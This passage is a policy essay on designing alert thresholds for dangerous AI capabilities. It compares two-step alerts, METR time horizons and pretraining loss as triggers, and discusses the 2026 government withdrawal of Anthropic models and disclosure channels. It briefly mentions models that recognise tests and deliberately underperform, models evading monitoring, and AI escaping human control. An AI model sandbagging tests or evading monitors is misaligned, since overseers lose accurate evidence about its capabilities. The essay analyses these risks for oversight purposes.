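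A second test won't catch what the first missed if both have the same blind spot. For example, a model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them may stay below the alert threshold on both.

The second test should therefore use a different method, different data and preferably different staff. If the first test is a set of written questions, the second could be a novice trial like those the Frontier Model Forum describes. Leaked answers would help the model with the questions but would do little to help a novice carry out the steps.

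### A cheap first step and a costly second

These figures suggest a two-step design. The first test, with a low threshold, triggers only a meeting, a second test and preparation of safeguards. The second test triggers the more disruptive measures, such as delaying a release or restricting access to a model.

To see when this is worthwhile, suppose a meeting and second test cost 1 unit and the costly measures cost 100 units. These numbers are invented. H is the harm the costly measures prevent when the danger is real.

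| Policy | Cost in 1,000 reviews | Dangerous cases acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Costly measures after the first alert | 116 × 100 = 11,600 | 18 |
| Meeting after the first alert, costly measures after the second | 116 × 1 + 24.2 × 100 = 2,536 | 14.4 |

Two steps are better than doing nothing if 14.4 × H is more than 2,536, so H must be more than about 1.8 times the cost of the measures. Acting on the first alert prevents harm in 3.6 more cases but costs 9,064 more, so it is the better policy when H is more than about 2,518, or 25 times the cost of the measures.

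The two-step design is best between those two values. Above 25 times, the advocates of a low threshold are right even about costly measures. A model that could help kill a million people is well above that level, and waiting for a second test before acting would risk more than it saves. In such cases, the panel could temporarily hold the release while the second test runs, then keep some restrictions on models with mixed results.

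The design also limits the damage to credibility, provided that the first step is never presented in a way that suggests the second. Ten developers reviewed quarterly would have 40 reviews a year, leading to between four and five panel meetings and to costly measures about once a year. The panel should tell participants in advance that five out of six meetings will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Officials who learn this only from experience may conclude that the test is broken. Even if it works as intended, there is a 43% chance that the first five alerts will all be false.

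The example simplifies reality in two ways. A dangerous capability usually stays once it appears, so a later review may catch what an earlier one missed, and the 2% will rise as models improve. A second test also has to finish in time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation that should take about a day but typically takes at least one or two weeks, because equipment fails and staff have to check for cheating. Laboratory trials with novices take much longer.

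### What carries over from other alert systems

The arithmetic carries over completely, but the evidence about human behaviour carries over less well.

The biggest difference between AI capability alerts and laboratory alarms or tornado warnings is feedback. Laboratory volunteers and tornado forecasters soon find out whether an alarm was true. AI developers have issued few capability alerts, and nobody has settled whether some of them were right. Officials therefore can't learn a false alarm ratio from experience and will have to judge alerts by the evidence behind them or by who issued them.

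AI capability alerts go to a smaller and more expert audience, which should reduce the harm from false alarms. A panel can study a probability, ask how the test works and order another test. Experiments found that false alarms did less harm when people were given probabilities, and also when they could check the alerts. Air traffic controllers, for instance, could check theirs against the radar.

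AI panels may not get an equivalent of the radar. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it see confidential evidence but kept the right to redact what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up, which may well be true. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but an official who reads them has to take much of the evidence on trust.

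Unlike tornado forecasters, AI developers also have a commercial interest in their alerts. An alert can advertise a model, but it can also delay the model's release and invite regulation, so people may suspect a developer of issuing alerts too readily or of withholding them. The studies of tornadoes, earthquakes and missile alerts can't show how much either suspicion reduces people's response to alerts, because the issuers were mostly public agencies.

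### Time horizons as a trigger

METR's time horizon is an attractive trigger because it gives a single number in units that anyone can understand. METR first has skilled people attempt each task and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its results. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

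where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. It measures difficulty, and a model may finish a task much faster than a person would.

In November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. On the previous set of tasks, METR had considered any reading above 16 hours unreliable. If a government set its alert at 40 hours, a working week, models would reach it in about two months at the current pace.

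ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times behind METR's chart. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to a reading of 27 hours, the true figure could be between 12 and 62 hours. Models might already have passed a 40-hour threshold, or might be more than six months away from it. Time horizons are therefore better for showing how fast capabilities are growing than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

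Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how a task's difficulty grows with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly grew between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis argues more broadly, in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, that a small rise in any benchmark score could mean a very large gain in real capability or almost none.

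This objection matters less for a trigger than for the lead-time formula. A trigger's threshold only requires that more dangerous models score higher, and Lewis accepts that benchmarks roughly meet this requirement. The lead-time formula assumes that officials can predict when a model will reach the dangerous level.

Choosing a 50% success rate could also hide a danger. Lewis points out that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate at all would be transformative. A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once.

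A long horizon on METR's tasks could also be a false alarm about AI's ability to do real work. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR's November update included some that required judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. OpenAI reported in the same month that its agents completed about 46% of the real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of about three hours, a ninth of METR's highest figure. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but the gap is large enough to matter. OpenAI's completion rate had doubled since March, so the alert might be only a year early.

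Finally, METR publishes horizons only for models that are already public, and its limited staff have to skip some of those. A trigger based on the published figures would come after release, too late to keep the model from attackers who had already used it. A government that wanted this trigger would need to have models measured before release.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders prefer perplexity, a measure that is available much earlier. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. Its logarithm, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better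 predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91; a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

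Altman and Brockman took up the idea a week later in their proposal for shared limits. They suggested that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin points out, they did not propose a number, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

A developer can calculate the measure before a model has learned to act as an assistant, which leaves more time to respond. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. METR's Ajeya Cotra called the measure a natural metric for setting limits.

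On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article on the proposal from 凤凰网, gives the figures, which use Anthropic's combined score for overall capability.

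| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

Suppose the danger began at a score of 145, so that only o3 was dangerous. Any limit on loss that caught o3 would also stop GPT-4.5. Unless it could separate models with nearly identical losses, it would stop GPT-4o and o1 too, producing one hit and three false alarms. A limit set to spare GPT-4o would probably miss o3. Moving the threshold can't fix this because loss, in signal detection terms, discriminates poorly between these four models.

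Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI and others taught models to reason at length before answering. An alert based on perplexity would have barely responded to one of the largest improvements in the field.

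Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by training a model in a way that makes its measured loss worse without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue unintended goals. If Kaplan is right, the limit could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

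Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test text each developer uses and on how its software divides text into pieces. Mowshowitz, who still finds the measure highly useful, thinks that how it changes across one company's models matters most at first. A more basic problem is that there is no known link between a given loss and a given danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart. Without such predictions, a limit at 0.70 would be little more than a guess.

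Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This fits the two-step design fairly well. An unusually low loss could justify a meeting during training, and the decision whether to restrict the model could depend on tests of the finished version. Because loss misses so much, developers should always test the finished model, even when its loss is normal.

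### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government imposed a costly measure on Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

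The 19 days alone do not make the withdrawal a false alarm. It would be a false alarm if officials examined the models and found less danger than they had feared, but a hit if Anthropic fixed a real weakness. The two sides might also have reached a bargain that had little to do with the models' abilities. Export controls normally keep technology from foreign users, so officials may have been worried about who could use the models, but their choice of law is poor evidence of their motive. To judge whether the order was a false alarm, outsiders would need to know which danger officials had in mind, what evidence they had and what changed by July.

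An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement. The colour-coded terrorism alerts had the same fault, since nobody outside the government could judge whether the alerts were right.

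Timing matters as much as secrecy. In the two-step design, officials would convene and run a second test before a model's release, when a delay costs the developer some sales. By 12 June, the public had been using Claude Fable 5 for three days, so customers had to stop using a product they already had, and anyone who meant to misuse it had already had the chance. A 30-day examination period is long enough for METR's usual one or two weeks of testing, but not for a long laboratory trial.

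### Who should receive the first alert?

A low first threshold works only if somebody is ready to receive weak evidence without making it public. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a government clearinghouse for this purpose. Developers, researchers and officials who find signs of a dangerous capability would report them to a coordinator, who would pass the important ones to the agencies and companies best placed to investigate and prepare defences. The proposal is modelled on how security researchers tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public.

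Such a channel keeps a doubtful first alert away from people who can't do anything about it, so a false alarm takes up only a few experts' time. It could also suppress a true alert, because a coordinator with too many reports, or with a political reason to avoid a dispute, could fail to pass on the evidence. A rule requiring that every report go to at least two agencies, and that the number of reports and their outcomes be published each year, would make this harder and provide the count of false alarms that the field lacks.

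Parts of an AI capability alert system already exist. At the Seoul summit in 2024, several countries' AI safety institutes agreed to share information about capability tests. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office and to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are closer to an early warning, because an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong.

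Most of these channels still rely on developers to report on themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations similar access to the company's own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices, monitor key measures and report incidents. This would address the commercial conflict better than changing the threshold in any way, as long as the evaluators could send an alert without the company's permission. If Anthropic could redact their evidence as it redacted METR's, officials would still struggle to check it.

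### Relying less on alerts

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for more effort to make society resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on its capabilities. If they are right, officials have longer between a dangerous test result and widespread harm than they would expect from the doubling times.

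Resilience includes repairing software flaws before attackers find them and spotting outbreaks early, whatever their cause. These defences work even when every test has missed the danger, and nobody has to decide first whether a particular model crossed a threshold.

Better defences also change the best threshold. In the two-step example, acting on the first alert was worthwhile if the preventable harm was more than 25 times the cost of the measures. Suppose the harm is 40 times the cost, and better defences reduce it to 20 times. The panel would then do better to wait for the second test, and would impose the measures 24 times per 1,000 reviews instead of 116.

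The approach has limits. A hospital can prepare for a cyberattack, but it is much harder to say what would make a society resilient to an AI system that escaped human control, the danger that most worries Altman, Brockman and Kaplan. Slow adoption also offers little protection if the first important use of AI is to speed up AI research inside a few companies, since those companies adopt new models immediately. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take that possibility seriously, though they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Defences take years to build, and somebody has to decide which to build first. Early, tentative alerts would help with that decision even if many proved false, because a repaired flaw or a better disease monitoring system is worth having anyway.
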